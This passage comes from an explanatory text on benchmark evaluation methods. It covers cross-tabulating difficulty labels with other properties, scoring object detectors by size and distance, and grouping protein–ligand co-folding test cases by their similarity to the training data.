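Nearly 10 of the 10.28 points therefore came from the mix of tasks. The easy level must contain a larger share of requirements from subsets with high pass rates than the extreme level does.

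The usual check on difficulty labels is whether accuracy falls as labelled difficulty rises. *OCTAVE*'s labels pass this check on the pooled data but fail it within the subsets, where the rank correlation between complexity and pass rate is between −0.002 and −0.080. The labels may describe design complexity correctly, but within a subset they barely predict which requirements agents will fail to meet.

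Noise in the scoring may hide a modest effect. The AI judge agreed with human testers on only 62% of 241 judgements. About a fifth of the games also got zero on all ten requirements, whatever their difficulty, because they apparently couldn't run. The drop of 7.18 points for games based on commercial ones could be real, but that subset averages only 50 requirements per level.

### Cross-tabulating difficulty with other properties

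Before publishing a difficulty curve, evaluators can use a cross-tabulation to check whether the mix of items changes with difficulty. They put the difficulty levels in the columns and another property, such as task type, source or length, in the rows, then count the items in each cell. If the proportions are similar in every column, that property can't explain much of the difference between levels. If they aren't, evaluators should compare the levels within each row and then average the differences, using the same row weights for every comparison. The same layout works for two kinds of novelty, such as the novelty of the protein and the novelty of the ligand in a binding prediction.

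Suppose a benchmark of 400 questions has these results:

| | Labelled easy | Labelled hard |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | 162 of 180 = 90% | 18 of 20 = 90% |
| Long text | 12 of 20 = 60% | 108 of 180 = 60% |
| All | 174 of 200 = 87% | 126 of 200 = 63% |

Scores are 24 points lower on the hard questions overall, but no lower among texts of similar length. With equal weights for short and long texts, the adjusted difference is zero, with a margin of error of about 13 points. That margin depends on the number of questions in each cell, and would be 8 points if every cell had 100. Evaluators should therefore report the number of items in every cell, and benchmark builders should try to fill the cells evenly.

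Platforms can't be compared on a category of tasks that only one of them has. All ten expert-designed games in *OCTAVE* are for PC, so Li, Xu and colleagues left them out when they compared platforms. The mobile games' lead on the publicly stated requirements then grew from 10.2 to 14.7 points, so adjusting for the mix of tasks can widen a gap as well as narrow it. The remaining PC and mobile games still differ in content and in some details of the scoring.

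Crossing many properties soon leaves too few items per cell. Four difficulty levels, five task types and three lengths make 60 cells, or about 17 items each in a benchmark of 1,000. It's usually better to cross difficulty with one or two properties that evaluators have reason to suspect of affecting the scores.

### When adjusting is wrong

In the table of short and long texts, whether to adjust for length depends on why the hard questions have long texts. If they came from a source that happens to use long texts, comparing questions of similar length correctly removes an accident of how the builder collected them. But if the questions are hard because the reader has to combine facts from across a long text, length is part of the difficulty. Adjusting for it would remove the effect the evaluator wants to measure, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the hard questions are no harder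 than the others.

The numbers are identical in both cases, so no statistical test on them can show which is right. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, makes this point about medical treatments. If a drug works partly by changing blood pressure, comparing only patients with the same blood pressure after treatment hides part of its benefit. But the drug can't change a patient's sex, so the comparison should adjust for sex if it affects both who gets the drug and who recovers.

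The existing results can't show whether length causes the failures on long questions, but evaluators could test this by adding irrelevant text to the short, easy questions. If accuracy fell from 90% to about 60%, length alone would be enough to cause the failures. If it stayed near 90%, the cause would more likely be something else about the long questions, such as their source or the need to combine distant facts.

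## Scoring object detectors by size and distance

A wrong answer to a question counts in that question's stratum, but an object detector can also report an object that isn't there. Such a false alarm has a predicted size and distance but no true ones, so evaluators need a rule for which strata it counts in. Different rules can give the same detector very different scores.

### How average precision works

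A detector draws a box around each object it reports and gives the box a confidence score. A user who acts only on the most confident predictions gets few false alarms but misses many objects. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off over all confidence levels. For one class of object, such as pedestrians, the calculation has four steps:

1. Sort the predictions from all images by confidence, highest first.
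2. Go down the list and match each prediction to a true object that no earlier prediction has taken. The two boxes must overlap enough or, in most of the 3D tests below, have centres close enough together. A prediction without a match is a false alarm.
3. After each prediction, compute the precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of true objects found so far).
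4. Average the precision over all levels of recall from 0 to 100%. At each level, use the best precision the detector achieves at that recall or higher, and use zero for levels it never reaches.

Benchmarks usually average the result over classes, and often over several matching thresholds as well.

Recall is easy to split by size and distance, since every true object has one of each. Precision is harder to split because it also depends on false alarms.

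### Which bin gets the false alarms

Suppose there are eight pedestrians, four of them nearer than 50 metres and four farther away. An invented detector makes eight predictions:

| Rank by confidence | Predicted distance | True pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 m | at 15 m |
| 2 | 25 m | at 25 m |
| 3 | 30 m | none |
| 4 | 49 m | at 51 m |
| 5 | 40 m | at 40 m |
| 6 | 35 m | none |
| 7 | 80 m | at 80 m |
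| 8 | 90 m | none |

The detector finds three of the four near pedestrians and two of the four far ones, and its overall AP is 54%.

It is a mistake to score the far bin by simply deleting the near pedestrians from the answer key and keeping all the predictions, because the three correct predictions of near pedestrians then become false alarms. Precision is 1/4 at the first far pedestrian (rank 4) and 2/7 at the second (rank 7). Step 4 uses the higher value for both, so AP is 50% × 2/7, or 14%.

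The usual remedy is to ignore objects outside the bin and the predictions matched to them, so that these predictions count as neither correct nor wrong. This leaves the two correct far predictions and the three false alarms. If all three false alarms count in every bin, precision is 50% at both correct predictions and AP is 25%. If each false alarm counts only in the bin of its predicted distance, the ones at 30 and 35 metres don't count in the far bin. Precision is then 100% at both correct predictions, and AP is 50%.

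Some evaluators instead bin predictions and true objects separately, each by its own distance, before matching them. The prediction at 49 metres goes into the near bin, while its pedestrian, at 51 metres, goes into the far bin. The far bin loses a correct prediction and the near bin gains a false alarm.

| Rule | AP, near bin | AP, far bin |
|---|---|---|
| Delete objects outside the bin, keep all predictions | 65% | 14% |
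| Ignore matches outside the bin, count false alarms in every bin | 69% | 25% |
| Ignore matches outside the bin, count each false alarm where the detector placed it | 69% | 50% |
| Sort predictions and objects separately | 65% | 25% |

Each rule except the first has its uses. Counting every false alarm in every bin can't show where false alarms occur. Counting them by predicted distance can, but relies on the detector's own estimate. Separate sorting treats a prediction as a user would, since the user sees only the reported distance, but it penalises small errors near a bin edge. Evaluators should state their rule, and readers should not compare far-bin scores that come from different rules.

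The example also shows that AP is not a weighted sum of stratum scores. With four pedestrians in each bin, the two bins' AP scores average 47% under the second rule and 59% under the third, but the overall AP is 54%.

### Why the number of objects matters

Even with a fixed rule, a bin's AP depends on how many objects it holds. Suppose bin k contains N_k objects and that, at some confidence level, the detector has a recall of R and has raised F false alarms. It has then made R × N_k correct predictions, so

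precision = R × N_k / (R × N_k + F)

If a detector has 50% recall and 10 false alarms in each of two bins, its precision is 50/60 = 83% in a bin of 100 objects but 10/20 = 50% in a bin of 20. Far bins often hold fewer objects than near ones, so they can have a lower AP for this reason alone.

*Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) proposes a normalised AP that replaces N_k with the same constant N for every group and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. With N = 50, precision is 25/35 = 71% in both bins.

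The correction assumes that a bin with more objects would not have more false alarms. This is reasonable if the false alarms come from the background, such as tree trunks that look like people, but less so if they come from the objects themselves, as when the detector draws two boxes around one person.

Normalising also removes the effect of rarity on precision, which users may care about. If pedestrians at 150 metres are rare, a larger share of the alarms at that distance will be false, and ordinary AP reflects this. Normalised AP is better for finding out whether distant pedestrians are harder to recognise. Publishing the recall and the number of objects for each bin helps readers assess both effects.

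### COCO's size classes

COCO is a widely used collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects from 80 categories. Its standard report includes a separate AP for three size classes, which depend on an object's area in the picture:

| Class | Area in pixels | Side of a square with that area | Approximate share of objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | under 1,024 | under 32 pixels | 41% |
| Medium | 1,024 to 9,216 | 32 to 96 pixels | 34% |
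| Large | over 9,216 | over 96 pixels | 24% |

COCO's scoring code uses the third rule in the example, ignoring matches outside the class and counting each false alarm by its predicted size. But it measures a true object by the area inside its outline and a predicted box by the area of the whole box, which moves some false alarms out of the small class. For example, a dog that fills 60% of a 40-by-40-pixel box has an area of 960 pixels and counts as small, while a false alarm with the same box has an area of 1,600 pixels and counts as medium.

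Matching is also stricter for small objects. COCO measures overlap as the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and averages AP over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%. Suppose a predicted box is the right size but is two pixels too far right and two pixels too low. For a 16-by-16-pixel object, the overlap is 62%, which passes three of the ten thresholds. For a 160-by-160-pixel object, it is just over 95%, which passes all ten. Part of the AP gap between small and large objects therefore comes from imprecise box placement rather than missed objects.

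### DETR and Faster R-CNN in 2020

A well-known tie on COCO shows what the size classes can add. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) introduced DETR, a detector that uses a transformer, a type of neural network first developed for language, to predict all the objects in a picture at once. They compared it with Faster R-CNN, an established detector that first proposes regions of the picture and then classifies them:

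| Detector | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, standard training | 40.2% | 24.2% | 43.5% | 52.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, improved training | 42.0% | 26.6% | 45.4% | 53.4% |
| DETR | 42.0% | 20.5% | 45.8% | 61.1% |
| DETR's lead over the improved version, in points | 0.0 | −6.1 | +0.4 | +7.7 |

(The paper's text gives the differences as −5.5 and +7.8, which don't quite match its table.)

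DETR and the improved Faster R-CNN are tied overall and nearly tied on medium objects, but they differ a lot on small and large ones. The result depends on the baseline, since DETR leads Faster R-CNN with standard training by 1.8 points overall and trails it by only 3.7 on small objects. The improved version has about as many parameters as DETR and was trained for longer than the standard one, but its 109 passes through the data are still far fewer than DETR's 500.

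The split fits how DETR works. DETR divides its input image into a coarse grid of 32-by-32-pixel cells. Even in photographs enlarged in the usual way, a small object is only one or two cells wide. DETR then compares every cell with every other cell, which helps it relate the distant parts of a large object. When Carion and colleagues removed this stage, AP fell by 6.0 points on large objects and 3.1 on small ones.

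A finer grid should help with small objects, but it takes more computation. Halving the cell width gives four times as many cells and 16 times as many pairs to compare. When Carion and colleagues tried this, total computation about doubled, and AP on small objects rose by only 2 points, to 22.5%.

### What the size classes changed

Later the same year, *Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) named poor performance on small objects and slow training as DETR's two main problems. Its detector compares each cell with a few selected points instead of with every other cell, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of cells. This lets the detector use several grids at once, from fine to coarse.

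| Detector | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 42.0% | 20.5% | 45.8% | 61.1% |
| Deformable DETR, basic version | 43.8% | 26.4% | 47.1% | 58.0% |
| Deformable DETR, final version | 46.2% | 28.8% | 49.2% | 61.7% |

The basic version gained 5.9 points on small objects but lost 3.1 on large ones, which the overall gain of 1.8 points doesn't show. The final version, which also proposes regions first and refines its boxes in steps, did better than both DETR and Faster R-CNN in every size class. It needed 50 passes through the training data instead of DETR's 500.

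Zhu and colleagues also tested the finer grids separately. Replacing one grid with several raised AP by 2.9 points on small objects, 0.3 on medium ones and 0.1 on large ones. This is good evidence that the coarse grid was a cause of DETR's weakness on small objects. The overall gain of 1.7 points alone would have been much weaker evidence, because it could have come from objects of any size.

The gap between small and large objects remained wide. *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (Vlachogiannis and Koutsomitropoulos, 2025) tested nine published detectors on COCO. Deformable DETR had the highest AP, at 44.5% overall, 26% on small objects and 59% on large ones. Its average recall was 40% on small objects and 82% on large ones, so the gap doesn't depend on how COCO assigns false alarms. YOLOS-Base, a detector built almost entirely from a transformer,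 had an AP of 16% on small objects and 61% on large ones.

All nine detectors use designs from 2021 or earlier, so these results don't show how well the best detectors of 2026 find small objects. Tests of driving systems are more recent, and they are relevant because distant objects look small to a camera. A pedestrian who appears 85 pixels tall at 20 metres would appear 27 pixels tall at 64 metres and 11 at 150 metres.

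### Detection by distance with cameras

*Foundation4D* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a model that detects objects in 3D from a car's cameras. The researchers tested it on 1,253 driving clips and averaged AP over five main classes (cars, people, riders, buses and heavy trucks) and over matching distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres:

| Range | AP |
|---|---|
| Full test | 38.0% |
| Within 64 m | 52.2% |
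| Within 108 m | 40.4% |
| 108 to 200 m | 11.2% |

The full score is only 2.4 points below the score within 108 metres, so it gives little sign of how poorly the model does beyond that distance. The 108-metre range includes the 64-metre range. Readers can't use subtraction to get a separate score for 64 to 108 metres, as they could with accuracy, because AP is not an average over objects.

The researchers sorted predictions and true objects into distance bins separately. In the invented example, this rule halved the far score compared with counting false alarms by predicted distance. The edge effect should be much smaller in the researchers' results. A match requires centres at most 4 metres apart, so only objects within 4 metres of an edge can lose their match, and the far bin is 92 metres deep. The rule therefore can't explain most of the drop from 40.4% to 11.2%.

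A fixed tolerance in metres explains more of it. A 1% error in the estimated distance is 0.2 metres at 20 metres, which passes all four thresholds, but 1.5 metres at 150 metres, which fails two of them.

### What velocity data adds

Lidar, which scans the surroundings with a laser, measures distance directly. Some lidar sensors also measure how fast each point is moving towards or away from the car. To find out what this adds, Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues (2026), in *AevaScenes*, trained four detectors with and without the velocity data and tested them on 10,000 frames. Predictions of vehicles had to be within 2 metres of the true centre. The table gives AP for all vehicles, moving or not, when the detectors see one frame at a time:

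| Detector | 0–100 m, without → with velocity | 100–200 m | 200–400 m | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 77% → 76% | 60% → 68% | 34% → 58% | 71% → 74% |
| DSVT | 76% → 78% | 64% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 72% → 75% |
| VoxelNeXt | 84% → 86% | 71% → 76% | 39% → 60% | 80% → 83% |
| TransFusion | 86% → 87% | 75% → 79% | 47% → 67% | 82% → 84% |

Velocity adds 2 or 3 points over the full range but 20 to 24 points beyond 200 metres. At that distance the laser hits an object only about 13 to 15 times on average, too few to show its shape well, but laser points that move together still stand out from the background. In line with this, the gain was 26 to 33 points for vehicles beyond 200 metres with only 5 to 10 laser points. When scoring vehicles grouped by number of laser points, Narasimhan and colleagues counted every false alarm in every group.

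Velocity data adds less when the detector receives five frames in a row, because it can then infer movement from the changes in position. The gain beyond 200 metres is only 4 to 6 points in that case. But collecting five frames takes half a second, in which a car at 60 mph travels 13 metres.

The scores beyond 200 metres leave out the hardest cases, because the test excluded ground-truth objects with fewer than five laser points. Four of the five authors work for Aeva, which makes the sensor.

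The results for moving objects alone are harder to interpret. Beyond 200 metres, velocity raised TransFusion's AP from 0% to 42% on moving pedestrians, but only from 0% to 15% on all pedestrians. Within 100 metres, TransFusion without velocity scored 53% on all pedestrians and 2% on moving ones. This gap is odd because a walking person looks much like a standing one in a single frame. The evaluators may have sorted predictions by predicted speed, so that a detector lost credit for finding a pedestrian if it got the speed wrong. If so, part of the gain on moving pedestrians comes from better speed estimates, and the scores for all pedestrians measure detection better.

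### A gain that grows with distance

A second viewpoint can also help with distant objects. Wu and Bai (2026), in *FFBL-Coop*, combine the view from a car's cameras with the view from a roadside unit (in the V2X-Seq dataset) or a drone (in Griffin-25M). They compared their full system with a version that doesn't merge the two views in areas the car's cameras already cover. To score each distance bin, they ignored cars outside it and the predictions matched to those cars.

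| Distance | Roadside unit, without → with merging | Gain in points | Drone, without → with merging | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 58.5% → 59.8% | 1.3 | 31.6% → 47.3% | 15.7 |
| 20–40 m | 53.4% → 57.6% | 4.2 | 22.3% → 61.1% | 38.8 |
| 40–50 m | 33.6% → 40.3% | 6.7 | 3.2% → 27.6% | 24.4 |

Merging with the roadside unit gives a small gain nearby and one about five times as large at 40 to 50 metres. Merging with the drone gives the largest gain in AP points at 20 to 40 metres, but the relative gain keeps growing with distance, with AP multiplied by 1.5, then 2.7, then 8.6.

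Camera coverage, rather than distance itself, may explain why the gain varies with distance. Wu and Bai also split the cars by which cameras covered them. For cars that both sets of cameras covered, merging added 14.3 points with the roadside unit and 29.9 with the drone. For all other cars, the scores changed by less than a point. If shared coverage is more common at some distances, the gain will vary with distance even if merging helps equally wherever the views overlap. A cross-tabulation of distance and coverage would test this.

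The matching threshold also affects how much AP falls with distance. With the roadside unit, the full system's AP, averaged over the four matching distances, is 33% lower at 40 to 50 metres than at 0 to 20 metres. At the strictest matching distance, 0.5 metres, it is 63% lower (10.9% against 29.6%). The system therefore found many of the distant cars that count as missed at 0.5 metres, but placed them inaccurately.

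### How far ahead a car needs to see

A reasonable objection is that distant objects matter less for driving, because a car that the detector misses at 150 metres will usually be closer and easier to detect a few seconds later. If so, weighting far and near bins equally exaggerates a fairly harmless weakness.

How far this is true depends on the car's stopping distance. With the same formula as in the earlier example of a bin edge, and again a delay of one second before braking, the distances are:

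| Speed | Hard braking (7 m/s²) | Gentle braking (2 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 28 m | 62 m |
| 97 km/h (60 mph) | 78 m | 207 m |
| 130 km/h | 129 m | 362 m |

In town, the objection is mostly right for obstacles more than about 60 metres away. It fails on a motorway, because a car at 130 km/h can't stop for a stationary vehicle that it first detects at 100 metres, even with hard braking. Stopping distances are longer on a wet road or for a heavy lorry.

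Narasimhan and colleagues argue that a car at 60 mph needs to detect obstacles at 400 metres, which gives it about 15 seconds to plan and slow down. That range is five times the stopping distance under hard braking and almost twice the distance under gentle braking, so stopping alone doesn't justify it. The extra range can still help the car change lanes early or drive more smoothly, but missing an obstacle at 350 metres is much less serious than missing one at 80.

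Bin edges based on stopping distance would show this difference. Hard braking from 60 mph takes 78 metres, which falls between 64 and 108 metres, the range that *Foundation4D* does not score separately. An evaluator testing for emergency braking at that speed would want a bin that starts at 78 metres and extends far enough to cover the distance the car travels during a few frames of confirmation.

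AP by distance also scores every frame separately, while safe braking depends on whether the detector finds an obstacle in time. Suppose a detector finds a stationary car in 30% of frames, at ten frames per second. If the misses were independent, it would find the car at least once within a second 97% of the time. In practice they aren't, because a car that is dark or partly hidden in one frame usually still is in the next. Evaluators can record the distance at which the detector first finds each obstacle and keeps finding it, then report the share of obstacles for which that distance is greater than the approaching vehicle's stopping distance.

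## Grouping test cases by similarity to the training data

AI models usually do better on test items that resemble their training data, so a high average may come mainly from those items. To check this, evaluators can group the items by their similarity to the training data. Unlike size or distance, this similarity depends on the model as well as the item, because an item may resemble one model's training data but not another's. Biochemistry offers detailed examples, since a public archive records when each known protein structure became available.

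### Predicting how a ligand binds

Many drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket in a protein. Biochemists call the molecule a ligand and call its position and shape in the pocket its pose. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 take the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure, and predict the 3D structure of the two together.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, introduced a benchmark for this task called Runs N' Poses. A prediction counts as a success if it meets two conditions:

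- The ligand's atoms are less than 2 ångströms from their true positions, by root-mean-square distance. (Two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms apart.)
- A score called LDDT-PLI, which measures how well the distances between ligand and protein atoms match the true ones, is above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The LDDT-PLI condition rules out predictions that place the ligand correctly in a badly modelled pocket. These made up 8.3% of all predictions.

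Runs N' Poses has 2,600 complexes, each a protein structure with one or more ligands. All became public after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of the four models tested, so no model trained on the same database entries. But a model may still have trained on near-copies, because laboratories keep publishing structures of the same important proteins with slightly different ligands. The largest cluster of related complexes has 171 structures of one protein from the virus that causes Covid-19.

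### The similarity score

To find near-copies, Škrinjar and colleagues compare each test complex with the structures available before the cutoff. They multiply two numbers for each pair. Pocket coverage is the share of the test pocket's amino acids that line up with the pocket in the training complex. SuCOS measures how far the two ligand poses overlap in volume and chemical features. The similarity of a test complex is its highest product over all training complexes:

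similarity = 100 × max (pocket coverage × SuCOS)

Suppose one training complex has the same pocket (coverage 1.0) but a very different ligand pose (SuCOS 0.25), and another has a nearly identical ligand pose (0.9) in a mostly different pocket (0.2). The products are 0.25 and 0.18, and the similarity is the larger one times 100, or 25. A high score requires a single training complex in which both the pocket and the ligand pose are similar.

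By this measure, 75% of the ligands in Runs N' Poses score above 50, as do 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters, an older, widely used benchmark. Simpler rules miss many of these near-copies. One common rule treats a protein as new if less than 40% of its sequence matches any training protein, but Škrinjar and colleagues found proteins below that threshold that had the same pocket and bound ligands in the same way as a training protein.

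### Success from familiar to unfamiliar complexes

Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix, and found that the success rate of all four rose with similarity to the training data. AlphaFold 3 was slightly ahead. The trend remained when the researchers kept only one complex from each cluster. It also remained when they scored the best of each model's 25 predictions instead of the one it ranked highest, so better ranking alone would not remove the trend.

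These results changed the interpretation of earlier high scores. Success on PoseBusters had seemed to show that co-folding models could place new ligands, but most of its complexes have a close relative in the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise ligand poses. As a comparison, they tested a simple program that takes the closest training complex and lays the new ligand over the old one. On familiar complexes it came close to AlphaFold 3, especially when only the 2-ångström condition applied. (The program had some help, because the researchers used the true pose to find the closest training complex.)

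The failures more often involved a new pose in a familiar pocket than an unfamiliar protein. Even at similarities of 30 to 40, the test protein shared on average more than 60% of its sequence with the protein in the closest training complex, and the models usually found the right pocket.

More training data did not clearly help with unfamiliar complexes. Boltz-2's training set included structures released up to June 2023, over 25,000 more than Boltz-1's. When Škrinjar and colleagues recalculated the similarities for this larger set, more test complexes counted as familiar, but the success rate at a given similarity did not noticeably improve. A newer model can therefore get a higher average on the same test because fewer of the items are new to it. Evaluators who compare models with different training data should recalculate the bins for each model.

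### The lowest bin in 2026

Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, tested four recent models on 90 ligands from the lowest bin, with similarities from 0 to 20. They also tested them on 526 ligands from FoldBench, a general benchmark. Each model made 25 predictions per complex, and the table gives the success rate of the prediction in which it had the most confidence:

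| Model | FoldBench | Lowest bin of Runs N' Poses | Successes in the lowest bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61.2% | 28.9% | 26 of 90 |
| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 27.8% | 25 of 90 |
| Protenix | 62.7% | 21.1% | 19 of 90 |
| OpenDDE | 55.3% | 15.6% | 14 of 90 |

Overall success rates on FoldBench and Runs N' Poses are similar, though the tests differ. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) found an average success rate of 60.4% for seven models on Runs N' Poses, after excluding complexes with several copies of the ligand. The models therefore succeed less than half as often in the lowest bin as overall. The order of the four models in that bin is less certain, since the 95% intervals for AlphaFold 3 (about 21% to 39%) and OpenDDE (about 9% to 24%) overlap.

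Even these low scores may overstate how well the models would do on new drugs. Škrinjar and colleagues found that successes at low similarity came mainly from ligands with more than 100 close chemical relatives in the training data, such as molecules that help many different enzymes work. The training data can contain many similar ligands even when a ligand's pose in a particular pocket is new.

The 90 ligands equal about 4% of the 2,311 that Škrinjar and colleagues could score for all four models, so doubling AlphaFold 3's success rate in the lowest bin would raise its overall score by only 1.1 points.

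### Claims of progress on unfamiliar complexes

Jang and colleagues' own method, SoupFold, combines the internal representations of several co-folding models. In the lowest bin, it raised OpenDDE from 14 successes to 22, Protenix from 19 to 23 and ESMFold2 from 25 to 26. None of the combinations beat AlphaFold 3, which had 26 successes, so SoupFold mostly brought weaker models closer to the best existing one.

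Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company that developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, reports a much larger improvement, with its new system, IsoDDE, more than doubling AlphaFold 3's accuracy in the lowest bin. According to Clinical Laboratory International, a trade publication, the company's technical report gives scores of 50% for IsoDDE and 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 3 scored 28.9% in Jang and colleagues' test, perhaps because the two tests used different ligands or settings. A score of 50% would be a large improvement over either result.

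The company measured both scores itself, and IsoDDE is proprietary. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi calls the system a major advance and says he is especially impressed by its results on unfamiliar molecules, but that outsiders know nothing about the details.

The benchmark's standard bins measure similarity to public structures from before the 2021 cutoff. If a developer also trains on private structures, these may include a near-copy of a complex in the lowest bin. Isomorphic Labs says that IsoDDE succeeds on complexes far from its training data, but nobody outside the company can check this without access to that data. In the same article, which Scientific American reprinted from Nature, Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, says he doesn't think proprietary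 data was essential to the result. An outside test on newly measured complexes, with similarities calculated against everything IsoDDE trained on, would settle whether the company's claim is true.

### Protein families and ligands in MIRAGE

A complex can be unfamiliar because of its protein, its ligand or the way they fit together. *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) treats the protein and the ligand separately for a different task, predicting how strongly a ligand binds.

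They used 18,759 complexes from PDBbind, a database of structures with measured binding strengths, and grouped the proteins into 2,203 families by sequence. They measured a family's familiarity by its number of structures in the database. This is only a stand-in for what each model trained on, which the developers have not fully disclosed. (ESMFold2's developers have not disclosed its training cutoff either, so some complexes in the lowest bin of Runs N' Poses may be less new to it than they appear.)

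The score is the correlation between predicted and measured binding strength. A correlation tends to be higher when the true values are more spread out, so the researchers included only complexes within a fixed range of binding strengths:

| Structures in the family | 1 | 2–5 | 6–20 | 21–80 | 81–300 | Over 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesso-1 | 0.105 | 0.225 | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.437 | 0.551 |
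| Boltz-2 | −0.030 | −0.007 | −0.008 | 0.420 | 0.371 | 0.585 |
| Random forest | 0.259 | 0.264 | 0.257 | 0.254 | 0.196 | 0.177 |

Nesso-1 and Boltz-2 are co-folding models that also predict binding strength. The random forest is a much simpler statistical model that uses only the ligand's chemical features and the protein's amino-acid composition. The researchers always tested it on families left out of its training, so, as one would expect, its accuracy doesn't rise with the size of the family.

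Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues then cross-tabulated family size with the ligand's chemical similarity to its nearest neighbour in the database, using three levels of each. These are the results for Nesso-1:

| Structures in the family | Correlation for moderately similar ligands | Complexes in that cell | Correlation for novel ligands minus correlation for similar ones | 95% interval for the difference |
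|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.10 | 228 | +0.26 | 0.01 to 0.50 |
| 6–80 | 0.48 | 253 | +0.09 | −0.13 to 0.33 |
| Over 80 | 0.53 | 270 | +0.03 | −0.21 to 0.27 |

For ligands of moderate similarity, the correlation rises from 0.10 in small families to 0.53 in large ones. It does not rise in the same way with chemical similarity. In families of 6 to 80 structures, the correlation is 0.44 for the 134 complexes with novel ligands and 0.35 for the 353 with similar ligands. Ligand similarity makes a significant difference only in the smallest families, where Nesso-1 did better on novel ligands. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues suggest that the similar ligands in those families often belong to series of near-identical molecules, which are hard to rank.

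A regression that included both family size and ligand similarity gave the same result. Errors were significantly smaller in larger families (t = −2.59, where values beyond about ±2 are significant at the 5% level). Neither ligand similarity (t = 0.18) nor its interaction with family size (t = 0.30) was a significant predictor of accuracy.

Nesso-1 is roughly as accurate on new ligands as on familiar ones, so splitting these complexes by ligand alone would hide its weaker results on proteins from little-studied families. This could mislead a drug project working on such a protein. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) reports that three co-folding models placed 90% to 92% of ligands unlike those in their training data in the right area of the pocket. However, all 489 complexes contained the same protein, so this result doesn't show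 how well the models would do on other proteins.

MIRAGE's results are compatible with those of Runs N' Poses, where models often failed even in familiar pockets, because the two benchmarks measure different things. Runs N' Poses compares ligands' binding poses, while MIRAGE compares their chemical features, and ligands with similar features can bind in different poses. A model might also identify which proteins tend to bind strongly without being able to predict where a ligand binds. Evaluators should therefore state which kind of similarity they used and, where possible, test more than one.

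Two checks support the MIRAGE result for Nesso-1. Only seven families have more than 300 structures, but leaving out any one of them changed the difference in correlation between the largest and smallest families by at most 0.015. The difference was also about the same for proteins that occur only once in the database (0.49, compared with 0.45 overall), so repeated proteins don't explain it. The Boltz-2 results are less certain because they cover only 583 complexes, compared with 3,289 for Nesso-1.

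### Simple baselines in the same strata

The overall correlation also ranks the models misleadingly. Over all complexes, with no limit on binding strength, Nesso-1 scores 0.588 and the random forest 0.479, but in families with at most five structures, the forest leads by 0.411 to 0.324. That lead is small but statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 0.007 to 0.167. The forest may have benefited from training on other families in the same database, but a much larger model can reasonably be expected to beat it.

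An even simpler program, which predicts the average binding strength of the protein's family and ignores the ligand, has an overall correlation of 0.564. It cannot predict which of two ligands binds more strongly to a protein. Nesso-1's overall correlation of 0.588 is therefore weak evidence that Nesso-1 can, although it may get its score in a different way.

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues also tested the models on 643 compounds for a viral protein with only two earlier public structures in its family. Ranking the compounds by molecular weight gave a rank correlation of 0.469 with measured binding strength, compared with 0.486 for Nesso-1 and 0.395 for Boltz-2. This is a single protein, but without the molecular-weight baseline, both models would have seemed to predict binding to it fairly well.

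### Are unfamiliar cases harder in themselves?

A model may score lower on unfamiliar complexes because it relies on memory or because those complexes are harder. Proteins with few known structures might have more flexible pockets, for example, which would make them harder for any method. A baseline that doesn't learn from the familiar complexes can help separate the two explanations. If the baseline does equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the model's decline. If the baseline declines too, the unfamiliar complexes are probably harder.

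Docking programs can serve as this baseline. They start from a known protein structure, try many ligand poses and score each one with a fixed formula. Škrinjar and colleagues gave Glide the true protein structure and the pocket's location, and counted the best of its 25 poses. On 727 complexes, Glide did about equally well at all levels of similarity to the training data, while AlphaFold 3 did worse on unfamiliar complexes. This suggests that placing the ligand is no harder in unfamiliar complexes once the pocket's shape is known.

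But AlphaFold 3 also has to predict that shape. When the researchers gave Glide AlphaFold 3's predicted protein structure instead of the true one, Glide's success also fell as similarity decreased. The decline remained even when they told Glide where the true pocket was, so the predicted pockets often had the wrong shape for docking. The test with the true structure can't show whether unfamiliar pockets are inherently harder to predict.

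MIRAGE includes a similar test, with a different result. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues chose 50 complexes whose protein was the only one in its family and 50 from families with more than 300 structures. A success here requires only that the ligand is within 2 ångströms of its true position:

| Method | Success, single-structure families | Success, large families | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
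| smina (docking with a fixed formula) | 62% | 86% | 24 |
| SigmaDock (learned docking) | 52% | 80% | 28 |
| DiffDock-L (learned docking) | 18% | 54% | 36 |
| Boltz-2, protein sequence only | 2% | 66% | 64 |
| Boltz-2, with related sequences | 46% | 66% | 20 |

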